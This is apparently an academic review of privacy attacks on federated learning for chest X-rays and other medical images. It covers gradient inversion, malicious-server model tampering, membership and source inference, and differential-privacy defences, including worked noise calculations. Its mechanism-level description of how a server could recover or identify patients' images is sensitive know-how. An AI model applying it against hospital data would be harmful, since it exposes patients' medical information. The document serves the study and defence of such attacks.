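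The attacker can also train a network to turn gradients directly into images. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, did this with photographs and faces, and found that the output is also a good starting point for an ordinary search. They assumed that the attacker gets training examples by feeding images into a hacked client. The operator of a federated server wouldn't need a hacked client, because it has the model and can compute gradients for any number of public X-rays.

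A realistic reconstruction can still be wrong. Guo and colleagues found that searching through a fixed generator produced images with similar content to the originals but didn't recover the originals. Valadi and colleagues started their attack from the true image with varying amounts of noise added. For networks that resisted the attack, the result was only about as good as the starting point, so prior knowledge couldn't replace information missing from the gradient.

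But an attack can take normalisation statistics from a second network. GradViT, which Valadi and colleagues mention, uses such statistics as a prior. It reconstructed 224 × 224 photographs from vision transformers, the family that includes the resistant ViT-B/16, and its developers reported that transformers leak more than convolutional networks.

The network's internal design can matter just as much. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), an attack called CI-Net, which adjusts the generator itself to fit each gradient, reached a similarity of 0.99 on small photographs, while the other attacks scored between 0.38 and 0.50. But Guo and colleagues found that CI-Net works only on networks that use the sigmoid function between layers. ResNet50 and DenseNet121 use a different function, so this score is little evidence of how well the attack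 would work on them.

### Servers that alter the model

The other attacks that Valadi and colleagues excluded require a malicious server that changes the model before sending it out. One method adds a linear layer at the front of the network. As with the simple classifier in the previous section, dividing the layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the input, or a blend if there were several inputs. To recover individual images, the attack has to separate them before they blend.

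Suppose one neuron in the extra layer responds to any X-ray with an average brightness above 0.3, and the next neuron to any above 0.4. A hospital trains on two X-rays with brightness 0.35 and 0.45. Both X-rays contribute to the first neuron's gradient, but only the brighter one contributes to the second's. Subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves only the darker X-ray's contribution, and the division then recovers that X-ray exactly. With hundreds of neurons and suitable thresholds, the server can separate many images at once. Public X-rays would help it choose the thresholds.

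*Aegis* explains that this works only while the batch is no larger than the number of neurons in the extra layer. With batches of ten, that limit matters little. Guo and colleagues found that image resolution and taking several local steps also made little difference. Large hospitals could therefore lose much of the protection their size gives them against an honest-but-curious server.

Another method changes the model's parameters but not its layers, so that all but one image in a batch produce almost no gradient. The attacker then only needs to invert the gradient of a single image, even if the hospital used a large batch.

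Guo and colleagues regard both methods as impractical because hospitals can detect them, and Valadi and colleagues argue the same. But detection requires someone to check the model, which Guo and colleagues recommend that clients do whenever they receive one. A clinic contributing two X-rays probably doesn't have staff who can do this, though a university hospital may. A malicious server could also tell hospitals to freeze their normalisation layers, which would make ordinary gradient inversion easier. This setting is common enough that it would be unlikely to raise suspicion.

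### Do results from photographs apply to X-rays?

Most of the evidence that the risk is low comes from everyday photographs, which differ from chest X-rays in several ways that matter.

Chest X-rays look much alike, with the lungs, heart and ribs in roughly the same places, so the attacker can start from an average chest. An average of photographs of unrelated subjects would be useless. X-rays also have one brightness value per pixel instead of three colour values, which leaves a third as many unknowns. Guo and colleagues proved an upper limit on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the number of unknowns, so the limit for a colour photograph is about 1.7 times that for an X-ray of the same size. This is only a rough indication, because the proof assumes a much simpler search problem than real networks present.

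On the other hand, similar images in the same batch are harder to separate. Guo and colleagues found that images with the same label have similar gradients. The cosine similarity between one image's gradient and the batch's gradient was about zero when all the labels in the batch differed, and 0.95 when four images shared a label. In photograph collections with 100 or 1,000 classes, a small batch may contain no repeated labels. In CheXpert, about nine out of ten X-rays have a finding, so a typical batch of ten in Ziegler's study would have nine identical labels. This should make X-rays harder to recover from batches than photographs.

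The similarity between chest X-rays therefore probably widens the gap in privacy risk between small and large hospitals. It helps protect a hospital with many X-rays, because an attacker struggles to tell them apart. This protection is lost when a hospital has only one X-ray, and the attacker can still use an average chest X-ray as a starting point.

Because chest X-rays look alike, a reconstruction can score well without showing what sets the patient apart, which also makes success easier to overestimate. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* describes an unprotected chest X-ray classifier with 91% accuracy as prone to reconstruction. The danger to patients depends on whether someone could match the reconstructed images to them, as in Hatamizadeh's matching test.

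### The Swedish hospital pilot

Disagreements about technical risk can affect whether hospitals use federated learning. In Sweden, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to train a shared model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The national AI centre, AI Sweden, supported the project. The Swedish privacy authority, IMY, advised the hospitals on the law in autumn 2022 and published its conclusions in March 2023.

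According to IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), the hospitals appeared to have a legal basis for training on their own patients' data. But IMY saw a risk that the model weights retain personal data, so that exchanging them could amount to disclosing patient data to the other hospital. Patient data is generally secret under Swedish law, and IMY didn't assess whether an exception applied.

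IMY's *English Summary* calls an attack by one hospital on the other's data "possible, albeit cumbersome". The hospitals estimated that it would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks of work. Nobody demonstrated such an attack on patients' records, and the project used no real personal data. IMY also stressed that its conclusion doesn't apply to every form of federated learning.

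Valadi and colleagues cite the case as an example of how fear of gradient inversion can stop a useful project. They write that, because of IMY's review, the project was not extended. One of them works at AI Sweden, so they may well have direct knowledge of this, but IMY's report doesn't cover what happened afterwards.

The report also doesn't mention gradient inversion. IMY considered two other attacks, membership inference and model inversion, both by a hospital that has the finished shared model and its own training data. Model inversion starts with an invented patient and changes details such as age and length of stay until the model predicts a readmission with near certainty. IMY says such a patient was probably in the training data. This is a weak inference, because a high prediction only means that the model assigns a high risk to this kind of patient, whether or not the patient exists.

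IMY may have overlooked a more direct attack. With only two hospitals, each may be able to work out the other's model from the average, and could then attack its partner's update as the server could. We can't tell from Valadi's findings how likely this is to succeed, because they concern images and the Swedish data was tabular.

The legal and technical assessments also use different standards. IMY concluded that it couldn't rule out a disclosure, while Valadi and colleagues ask whether an attack is probable, so both can be right about the same system. Ziegler and colleagues are closer to IMY because they argue that a practical attack, even under limited circumstances, is enough to consider the training process vulnerable.

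Valadi and colleagues say Swedish policy has since become more favourable. Citing a 2026 government inquiry, they report that officials increasingly see federated learning as a way to share data responsibly, provided the specific privacy risks are properly assessed.

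## Inferring whose images were used, and from which hospital

Someone who already has a copy of a patient's X-ray, such as an insurer with one from an old claim, could find out whether it helped to train a model (membership inference) and which hospital supplied it (source inference). Neither attack requires rebuilding the X-ray from an update. They work largely because a model tends to make smaller errors on images it has trained on.

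### Membership inference

Training lowers a model's loss (a measure of its error) on the training images. Part of the improvement carries over to images from new patients. The rest comes from overfitting, in which the model memorises details of individual training images, and it leaves the loss lower on those images than on new ones.

For a classifier, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose an attacker tries six X-rays on a model:

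| X-ray | In the training data? | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 4 | No | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 5 | No | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 6 | No | 0.40 | 0.92 |

In the simplest attack, the attacker picks a loss threshold and treats every X-ray below it as a training image. *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the attacker already knows a few training images and uses their average loss as the threshold. If that average is 0.15, the attacker correctly identifies X-rays 1 and 2, misses 3 and wrongly includes 4. The training image has the lower loss in eight of the nine possible pairs of a training image and a non-training image, so the attack's AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

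X-ray 4 is probably just easy to classify. Stronger attacks account for this by training extra models on other data and checking whether the target model is unusually confident about the X-ray compared with those models. The server in a federation can also track an image's loss from round to round. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap in loss between training images and other images widened considerably after about 60 rounds.

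What membership reveals depends on how the hospitals chose their patients. For a model trained on CheXpert, it would reveal only that someone had a chest X-ray at Stanford between 2002 and 2017. If the training data came only from patients with a particular disease, membership would reveal the diagnosis.

### Source inference

*Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simple way to find out which client a training record came from. The server receives every client's model, so it can compute each model's loss on the record and assign the record to the client whose model has the lowest loss. If the models from hospitals A, B, C and D have losses of 0.62, 0.58, 0.21 and 0.65 on an X-ray, the server assigns it to C.

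The attack also works if clients send gradients, because the server can apply each gradient to the shared model to get that client's model. In a third method, clients send only their predictions on a set of public images. The server uses these predictions to train an imitation of each client's model and compares the imitations' losses.

Hu and colleagues worry that when hospitals jointly train a COVID-19 model, learning that a patient's record was in the training data would reveal that the patient had been tested, and the hospital's location could expose the patient to further discrimination. Another hospital in the federation normally can't tell which hospital a record came from, because it sees only the average of the others' models. With only two hospitals, however, membership inference is enough, since any training record that isn't hospital A's must be hospital B's.

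The justification for choosing the lowest loss comes from Bayes' rule. Before looking at the models, the server gives each of K hospitals the same probability, 1/K. Hu and colleagues then assume that training is partly random and that parameters with a lower total loss on a hospital's records are more likely to result. Under this assumption, and taking the hospital's other records as known, the odds that a record belongs to hospital k are

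(1 / (K − 1)) · exp((ℓ₀ − ℓₖ) / γ)

Here ℓₖ is the loss of hospital k's model on the record, and ℓ₀ is a kind of average loss for models trained on the same hospital's other records but not on this one. The number γ describes how random the training is. With ten hospitals, the starting odds are 1/9. If ℓ₀ = 0.9, ℓₖ = 0.1 and γ = 0.4, the exponential is about 7.4, and the odds rise to 0.82, a probability of 45%. If ℓₖ equals ℓ₀, the probability stays at 10%. The full result averages over the ways the other records could be divided among the hospitals.

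Hu and colleagues tested the attack on ten clients, taking 100 training records from each. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table shows the success rate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for different values of the Dirichlet parameter α:

| What clients send | α = 100 (even labels) | α = 1 | α = 0.1 (very uneven labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 17.6% | 28.5% | 58.3% |
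| Models after 1 local pass | 16.6% | 26.3% | 56.8% |
| Models after 5 local passes | 47.8% | 49.9% | 60.9% |
| Models after 10 local passes | 51.1% | 55.8% | 62.5% |

These figures are from the best of 20 rounds, which makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is. Random guessing on 1,000 records could reach almost 12% accuracy in its best round. The 12.1% that Hu and colleagues report for handwritten digits with evenly distributed labels is therefore little evidence of a leak, but the CIFAR-10 results are well above 12%.

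### Memorising a record or recognising a hospital

A hospital's model can have the lowest loss on an X-ray because it memorised that X-ray, or because it is good at the kind of X-ray the hospital usually takes. The formula for the odds separates these causes. If a hospital mostly treats pneumonia, even a model that never saw this pneumonia X-ray will have a low loss on it, so ℓ₀ is low and a low ℓₖ is little evidence of memorisation. But the attack compares only the hospitals' losses and does not use ℓ₀. The derivation also assumes that an image's content is unrelated to which hospital it came from, which is false when hospitals have different labels.

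When a Dirichlet draw with α = 0.1 divides a class among ten clients, the client with the largest share gets about two thirds of the images on average. A server that knew the split could therefore name the source of a random image correctly about two thirds of the time, using only the image's label and without any memorisation by the model. This is more than the 58.3% in the experiment, though the comparison is only approximate because Hu and colleagues took the same number of records from each client. At α = 100, the largest share is only about 11.5%, so labels hardly help.

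The 51.1% success rate with even labels and ten local passes must therefore come mostly from memorisation. With very uneven labels, going from one pass to ten raised the success rate by only 5.7 percentage points, probably because the server could already identify most clients by their labels.

Memorisation also depends on the task. On handwritten digits with even labels, ten passes raised success only from 12.1% to 13.5%. With very uneven labels, success fell from 58.4% to 42.3%. Hu and colleagues think this is because the extra training also improved the models on other clients' digits. CheXpert is probably more like the photographs in this respect, because some of its labels are wrong and a model can only fit a wrongly labelled X-ray by memorising it.

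In the 36-hospital simulation by Ziegler and colleagues, recognising that an X-ray shows a child would reveal a lot about which hospital it came from. Only 14 of the hospitals are children's hospitals, and two of these each hold 350 of the 1,154 children's training images. Always guessing the same one of these two would be right for 30% of the children's images, compared with 3% for a random guess among all 36 hospitals. The five large adult hospitals are too alike to be distinguished by recognition, so they could be told apart only through memorisation.

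To separate memorisation of training images from recognition of the hospital, researchers could run the attack on images that each hospital held back from training. If the server assigned these to the right hospital as often as it did the training images, it would be recognising the hospital rather than memorised images. Hu and colleagues used only training records as targets. The distinction matters because a hospital can reduce memorisation by changing how it trains, but this doesn't change which patients it treats, so a children's hospital may still be recognisable from its patients' ages.

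### Matching an image to an update

Picking the hospital whose model has the lowest loss on an X-ray may not work for very small hospitals. A large hospital takes thousands of training steps per round, so its model could improve more on an X-ray it never trained on than a tiny hospital's model improves on its only X-ray. The server can avoid this problem by comparing gradients instead.

To infer which hospital trained on a given X-ray, the attack computes the gradient that the X-ray would produce on the shared model and measures its cosine similarity with each hospital's update. If a hospital took one plain gradient step on this X-ray alone, the similarity is 1, whether or not the model has overfitted. A hospital with one X-ray is therefore almost completely exposed to anyone who has a copy of that X-ray and can see the update.

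The match between an image's gradient and the hospital's update weakens as the hospital trains on more images. If a hospital takes one step on n images whose gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, each image's gradient has a similarity of 1/√n with the update. That is 0.32 for ten images and 0.01 for 10,000. But X-rays with the same label tend to have similar gradients, so the gradient of an X-ray from outside the hospital can also be similar to the update, which makes the training images harder to recognise.

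An attack called FedMIA infers whether a hospital trained on a scan by comparing that hospital's update with those of the other hospitals. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) tested it on hospital scans in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*. For example, a scan's gradient might have a similarity of 0.12 with hospital A's update, and 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 with those of three other hospitals. The other three average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so A's similarity is 3.5 standard deviations above their average. The attacker concludes that A trained on the scan.

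### Label skew and membership inference

Label skew also makes membership inference more successful. Bai and colleagues ran one version of FedMIA against ten clients that trained on the photographs in CIFAR-100:

| Labels | AUC | Training images found, with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.83 | 12.6% |
| α = 10 | 0.85 | 26.5% |
| α = 1 | 0.91 | 58.6% |
| α = 0.5 | 0.96 | 76.0% |

The last column matters more to patients than the AUC. If an attacker checks 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means wrongly flagging about ten people. With even labels, the attacker also correctly flags about 13 members, so just over half of the people flagged were in the training data. At α = 0.5, the attacker correctly flags 76 members, which raises that share to almost nine in ten.

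Some of this increase may again come from recognition. If images from outside the client's dataset have a different mix of labels, an attacker can rule many of them out without detecting any memorisation.

Bai and colleagues found that when only some clients defend themselves, those clients' training images become harder to tell apart from images outside the federation, but easier to tell apart from those of undefended clients. A hospital that takes precautions alone could therefore make its patients' images easier to pick out within the federation.

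CoFedMID addresses this by having several clients work together. In each round, each client trains mainly on certain classes, and the group adds noise that cancels out in the average. With two of the ten clients taking part, the AUC at α = 0.5 fell from 0.96 to 0.66. The method would probably work less well for chest X-rays, because a model that only separates normal from abnormal X-rays has just two classes to divide among the group, and a hospital with one X-ray cannot leave any out.

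### Smaller clients are easier to attack

Most experiments with uneven labels also make clients unequal in size. Németh and colleagues avoided this on two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by giving all ten clients the same mix of classes but different numbers of images, typically between 1,000 and 10,000. They attacked each client's final update with the simple loss threshold and measured the attack's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 100 if every answer is right. They then calculated the correlation between this advantage and the logarithm of the client's dataset size:

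| Parameters in the model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | FEMNIST (handwriting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | −0.62 | −0.54 | −0.71 |
| 100,000 | −0.65 | −0.70 | −0.65 |
| 400,000 | −0.57 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| 1.6 million | −0.87 | −0.90 | −0.75 |

All twelve correlations are negative, so smaller clients were consistently easier to attack. A correlation of −0.54 means that size accounts for about 29% of the variation in the attack's advantage, and −0.90 means 81%. This is good evidence that size affects a client's vulnerability even when the labels are the same across clients.

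Attacks could still be weak despite the strong correlation. In the paper's main CIFAR-10 experiments, three attacks on ordinary FedAvg had an average AUC of only about 0.53 with the 100,000-parameter model. Larger models were more accurate but also more vulnerable, which is a concern for hospitals because networks such as DenseNet121 are larger still.

The study also provides little evidence about the smallest hospitals. Németh and colleagues left out clients with fewer than 400 images because the attacker knew too few of their training images to set a reliable threshold. All 31 of the smaller hospitals in Ziegler's simulation would fall below that cutoff, while the five large ones have well over 10,000 images each. If the trend continues below 400 images, the smallest hospitals are the most exposed, but these correlations can't confirm that it does.

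### Remedies for heterogeneity do little for privacy

On the handwriting data, Németh and colleagues tested FedProx, which keeps a hospital's model close to the shared one, and a version of FedAvg that uses momentum. Across eleven ways of training, neither changed the AUC of the loss-threshold attack by more than 0.006, although FedProx might be expected to make hospitals' models harder to tell apart. With ordinary FedAvg and the larger model, both made the attack very slightly more successful. Németh and colleagues write that most methods improved in privacy as well as accuracy, but the changes are about the size of the differences between repeated runs.

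Their FedProx penalty was very weak, at μ = 0.001. Raggio and colleagues used μ = 3 and still found severe leakage, but they didn't run the attack without FedProx for comparison.

In *FinP*, Zhao, Srewa and Elmalaki (2025) found that FedAlign, another method for uneven data, protected against source inference no better than ordinary FedAvg. With either method, the server traced about 31% of CIFAR-10 records to the right client. Hu and colleagues expect their attack to work with FedProx and SCAFFOLD too, because the server still receives each client's model. SCAFFOLD may even reveal more to the server, since clients also send it information about their own gradients.

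None of this is surprising, because a hospital's model can stay fairly close to the shared one while still memorising its patients.

### Unequal risk between clients

An average success rate can hide large differences between clients. Zhao and colleagues studied 30 volunteers whose phones recorded their movements, treating each volunteer as a client. The server identified the right volunteer for 19% of records on average, but the gap between the most and least exposed volunteers was 48 percentage points, so the server was right about half the time or more for at least one person. They warn that people with disabilities could face a higher risk because their movements are unusual. By the same reasoning, patients at a children's hospital could be more exposed in a federation made up mostly of adult hospitals.

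Their method, FinP (short for fairness in privacy), tries to reduce these differences. Each client measures how sharply its loss changes when the model's parameters change slightly, a sign of overfitting. The server scores each client by how far it differs from the rest. Clients with high scores train with a stronger penalty against predictions that change abruptly with the input, and the server gives their models less weight.

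The score uses absolute differences, so a client that overfits much less than the others also gets a high score and is wrongly penalized more. Lowering a client's weight also doesn't hide its update from the server.

The results varied between datasets:

| Data | Mean success, FedAvg | Mean success, FinP | Gap between clients, FedAvg | Gap between clients, FinP | Accuracy, FedAvg | Accuracy, FinP |
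|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.9% | 10.1% | 28 points | 12 points | 77.6% | 78.5% |
| FEMNIST, strongest penalty | 39.3% | 30.7% | 40 points | 41 points | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| Phone movements | 19.3% | 19.3% | 48 points | 48 points | 77.0% | 76.1% |

On CIFAR-10, FinP made the attack no better than guessing without lowering accuracy. With a simpler network on the same photographs, however, the attack's success rate fell only from 40.9% to 31.9%. On the handwriting data, FinP reduced the average risk but lowered accuracy by five percentage points, and the gap between clients stayed about the same. On the movement data, it had little effect.

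The published figures also don't reliably show how the worst-off client fared. For the movement data, Zhao and colleagues give 22.4% as the highest success rate for any single client under FedAvg. But if two clients are 48 points apart, one of them must have a rate of at least 48%, so the 22.4% probably measures something else, such as the average in the worst round.

### Evidence from medical scans

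Hu et al., Németh et al., Bai et al. and Zhao et al. did not test medical images. Their evidence on label skew, client size and unequal risk comes from small photographs, handwriting, shopping records, synthetic data and phone sensors. It is reasonable to expect the same tendencies with chest X-rays, but the percentages could be very different. Hospitals often use larger networks, which may memorise more. They also often start from parameters trained on other images, which may reduce how much the network has to learn from each patient.

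The study by Raggio and colleagues does use hospital data, but the data are brain scans. Four centres trained a model that turns an MRI scan into a synthetic CT scan for planning radiotherapy. Each centre had only 14 to 29 patients and used about 70% of them for training. The model had about 27 million parameters, and training lasted 20 rounds.

FedMIA identified the training scans with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99 at all four centres. Severe leakage therefore occurred within twenty rounds, even though the gap in Bai's experiment widened mainly after round 60. The attacker had the original MRI and CT images, which Raggio and colleagues describe as the best case for the attack. The server also had access to each centre's separate update, which secure aggregation would prevent.

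The result may again combine memorisation with recognition. The centres used different scanners and settings, and FedMIA compares how well a scan matches one centre with how well it matches the others. If the scans not used for training came from other centres, the attack could have done well partly by recognising each centre's scanner. Raggio and colleagues don't say where those scans came from. In a fair test, they would come from patients at the same centre who were left out of training.

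The same federation resisted gradient inversion. Raggio and colleagues made the attack easier by reducing the batch to a single slice, but after 30,000 search steps it recovered only the rough outline of the head, at about 11 decibels. They think the network's active normalisation layers helped protect the scans. Inversion has to find one image among an enormous number of possibilities, whereas membership inference only has to check an image the attacker already has. A hospital that tests its federation only for reconstruction could therefore miss a serious leak.

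## Differential privacy for hospitals of unequal size

A hospital can add random noise to its update so that the update reveals little about any single X-ray. Differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much the update reveals, and that limit holds against every attack, including future ones. But a hospital with one X-ray needs much more noise than a hospital with 26,000 to get the same guarantee.

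### What the guarantee promises

Let M be a procedure that involves chance, such as training a model with added noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra X-ray. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the output is equally likely with and without the X-ray, so it reveals nothing about the X-ray. Including the X-ray can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, and about 403 times as likely when ε = 6. The small term δ allows rare outputs to exceed these limits.

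The guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the output. If a hospital adds the noise before sending its update, the server can average, store or attack the update, and the same ε and δ still apply. But privacy losses add up over rounds, so a hospital that trains for more rounds needs more noise in each round to keep the same guarantee.

### DP-SGD step by step

The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a version of ordinary gradient descent. Each step goes like this:

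1. Pick a batch at random. With n images and an intended batch size of B, each image has a chance of B/n of being in the batch.
2. Compute the gradient of each image separately.
3. Clip the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
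5. Divide by B and update the model.

The number σ is the noise multiplier. Suppose C = 1 and the batch has two images with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so clipping scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays the same. The sum is (0.9, 1.2), and the hospital adds noise to both entries. Clipping ensures that adding or removing one X-ray changes the sum by at most C. Without this limit, a single unusual X-ray could change the sum by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it.

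Ziegler and colleagues chose C by measuring typical gradient lengths on about 600 children's X-rays that none of their simulated hospitals held. They got 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.62 for ResNet50. These values may not suit the adult X-rays, which make up 99% of the training data.

Step 2 requires that an image's gradient not depend on the other images in the batch, so Ziegler and colleagues froze the batch normalisation layers. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, describe an alternative, group normalisation, which rescales each image using only its own values.

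### Why a large hospital needs less noise

The smallest of the five large hospitals in Ziegler's simulation has 26,344 images. One pass over them takes about 2,635 steps and uses each X-ray about once. An attacker doesn't know which step used a particular X-ray, and each step has its own noise. A hospital with one X-ray also uses it once per pass, but in a single step, so the attacker knows which step used it.

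Ziegler and colleagues measured the total privacy loss with Rényi accounting, which tracks the loss at a chosen order λ and adds it up over the steps. At λ = 2, the loss from one step is

ln(1 + q² · (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

where q is the chance that an image is in the batch. If the batch contains the whole dataset, q = 1 and the formula reduces to 1/σ². Suppose both hospitals use σ = 1.76 for ten rounds:

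| | Images | q | Steps | Loss per step | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny hospital | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Large hospital | 26,344 | 0.00038 | 26,350 | 0.000000055 | 0.0014 |

With the same noise, the large hospital's patients lose about 2,200 times less privacy, so the large hospital can use less noise and still meet the same ε. Ziegler and colleagues don't list their noise multipliers, but their preprint gives the final ε and λ for every hospital. These values imply a σ of about 0.45 for the large hospitals.

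This saving requires truly random batches. Mokhtari and colleagues point out that ordinary training instead splits the dataset into batches, so a hospital that switches to DP-SGD must also change how it picks images for each batch.

The 25 hospitals with ten images or fewer put all of them in every batch, so they gain no privacy from random sampling. A hospital with ten images still has one advantage over a hospital with one image, because both add the same noise to the sum of their gradients, but the larger hospital divides that noise by ten.

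### The noise at a hospital with one X-ray

For the hospitals with one to ten images, Ziegler and colleagues report ε = 6.0 at λ = 2.5, with δ = 0.01. This is enough to work out the noise. A full-batch step has a loss of λ/(2σ²), so ten steps have a loss of 10 · 2.5/(2σ²) = 12.5/σ². Converting this to ε gives

ε = 12.5/σ² + (ln(1/δ) − ln λ)/(λ − 1) + ln((λ − 1)/λ)

With the numbers filled in, this is

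6 = 12.5/σ² + 2.46 − 0.51

So σ² is about 3.09 and σ is about 1.76. The published order of 2.5 suggests this value is right. An older, looser conversion would give a σ of 2.07, but the accounting would then have produced an order of about 3.0.

DenseNet121 has about 7 million parameters, and each of them gets noise with a standard deviation of 1.76C. The length of the whole noise vector is about

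1.76C · √7,000,000 ≈ 4,700C

The clipped gradient has a length of at most C, so the noise is at least 4,700 times as long. The gradient inversion attack that Ziegler and colleagues used searches for an image whose gradient points in the same direction as the update. With this much noise, the cosine similarity between the update and the true gradient is about 0.0002, less than two random directions would typically have, so the update provides practically no information to guide the search.

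An attacker who already has a copy of the X-ray can detect its contribution much more easily, by computing its gradient and looking at the update only along that direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of just 1.76C. Over ten rounds, the X-ray's contributions can add up to 10C, while the noise partly cancels out and its standard deviation grows only to about 5.6C. The X-ray can then stand out by 1.8 standard deviations.

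This sets a limit on membership inference. The table gives the noise at a hospital with one X-ray for each privacy budget in Ziegler's study, and the highest possible success rate for an attacker who starts with even odds and knows everything except whether the X-ray was used:

| ε | e^ε | Noise multiplier | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,026 | 1.21 | 90% |
| 6 | 403 | 1.76 | 82% |
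| 3 | 20 | 3.13 | 69% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.95 | 59% |

Real attacks would probably succeed less often than the differential privacy bound allows. Even so, ε = 6 gives much stronger protection against reconstructing an X-ray than against recognising one that was used in training.

The definition also fits a one-image hospital badly, because it compares training on the X-ray with training on nothing. The server already knows that the hospital has an X-ray, but not what it shows. Two clipped gradients can be up to 2C apart, so the same noise hides the difference between two X-rays less well than it hides the presence of one. By the same accounting, the ε for telling two X-rays apart is about 16, compared with 6 for detecting the presence of one, and the highest possible success rate is 96% instead of 82%. The worst case is two gradients that point in opposite directions. This is roughly what happens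 if one X-ray is normal and the other shows a finding, so the diagnosis may be one of the least protected facts about the patient.

### Choosing δ for a tiny hospital

A procedure that published each record with probability δ, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition. With 10,000 records and δ = 1/10,000, it would expose one patient on average. Researchers therefore keep δ below 1/n. Ziegler and colleagues used

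δₖ = min(0.9/nₖ, 0.01)

δ is about 0.00003 for a large hospital and 0.01 for the 27 hospitals with 70 training images or fewer. The paper describes 0.01 as a minimum, but in the formula it is a maximum.

Keeping δ below 1/n caps the expected number of exposed patients at a hospital, but each patient presumably cares more about their own risk. A δ of 0.01 allows a 1% chance that the limit fails, nearly 300 times the chance at a large hospital. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend a rule that works even less well here, setting δ to the largest power of ten that is no greater than 1/n. This gives a sensible 0.000001 for the whole of CheXpert, but for a hospital with one X-ray it would give δ = 1, and the hospital could publish the X-ray and still satisfy the definition.

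Gaussian noise's protection weakens gradually, rather than publishing an X-ray outright 1% of the time, so the same noise satisfies many pairs of ε and δ. A noise multiplier of 1.76 gives ε = 6 with δ = 0.01, or ε of about 10.3 with δ = 0.000001. To get both ε = 6 and δ = 0.000001, the hospital would have to raise its noise multiplier to about 2.8. Choosing one small δ for every patient in the federation would make more sense than giving patients at small hospitals a weaker guarantee.

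### Protecting images or patients

Standard DP-SGD protects individual images. CheXpert has about 3.4 images per patient. Ziegler's simulation uses only frontal views, so its average is a little lower, but many patients still have several X-rays.

Suppose a small hospital puts all its images in one batch, and several of them show the same patient. Removing the patient then changes the sum of the gradients by up to C for each image. With the noise from the earlier example and δ = 0.01, the patient's ε is:

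| X-rays of the same patient | ε for the patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 29 |

At ε = 29 the formal guarantee is practically meaningless. The same problem takes a different form at large hospitals, where a patient's X-rays rarely end up in the same batch, but a patient with six X-rays appears in about six times as many training steps as a patient with one.

The solution is to treat each patient, rather than each image, as the unit of privacy. The hospital picks patients at random, averages the gradients of each patient's X-rays and clips the average to length C. Removing a patient then changes the sum of the clipped averages by at most C. The hospital has to add more noise, because it has fewer patients than images, so each patient is in the batch more often. The two methods are the same for a hospital with only one X-ray.

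Ziegler and colleagues kept all of a patient's images at one hospital, which stops the patient's privacy losses from adding up across hospitals but not within that hospital. Sinhal and colleagues also divided their data by patient, but their guarantee, like Ziegler's, covers individual radiographs.

### What the noise did to accuracy

Ziegler and colleagues trained both networks with four privacy budgets. The table shows the mean AUC over the hospitals' test sets:

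| Privacy budget | DenseNet121 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.935 | 0.938 |
| ε = 10 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| ε = 6 | 0.937 | 0.764 |
| ε = 3 | 0.854 | 0.711 |
| ε = 1 | 0.800 | 0.622 |

On the five large hospitals, which have nearly all the test images, DenseNet121's AUC fell by an average of 0.03 at ε = 6, although the model appears to lose nothing there and even does slightly better than at ε = 10, where there is less noise. The average loss on these hospitals was also 0.03 at ε = 10, and it was 0.06 at ε = 3. If their AUC was close to the 0.85 average for all hospitals with CheXpert images, a loss of 0.03 means that the model ranks 18% of pairs of positive and negative images wrongly instead of 15%.

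This does not show in the mean because some test sets are tiny. If all 22 hospitals with test images count equally, a loss of 0.03 at five of them lowers the mean by only 0.007, and one lucky pair of X-rays at a hospital with three test images can more than offset that. Ziegler and colleagues also call the training at ε = 1 unsuccessful, despite its mean of 0.800.

The private models also trained for at most 10 rounds, compared with 20 for the models without noise, so some of the loss may come from shorter training.

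Nearly all the damage from noise must come from the large hospitals. At a large hospital, the noise in each step is about 119C long after dividing by the batch size. Over 2,635 steps it partly cancels out, adding up to about 6,100C. The X-rays' gradients would add up to 2,635C at most, if they all pointed the same way, so the noise is at least 2.3 times as long as the useful part of the update. Averaging five such hospitals brings the noise and the useful part to about the same length.

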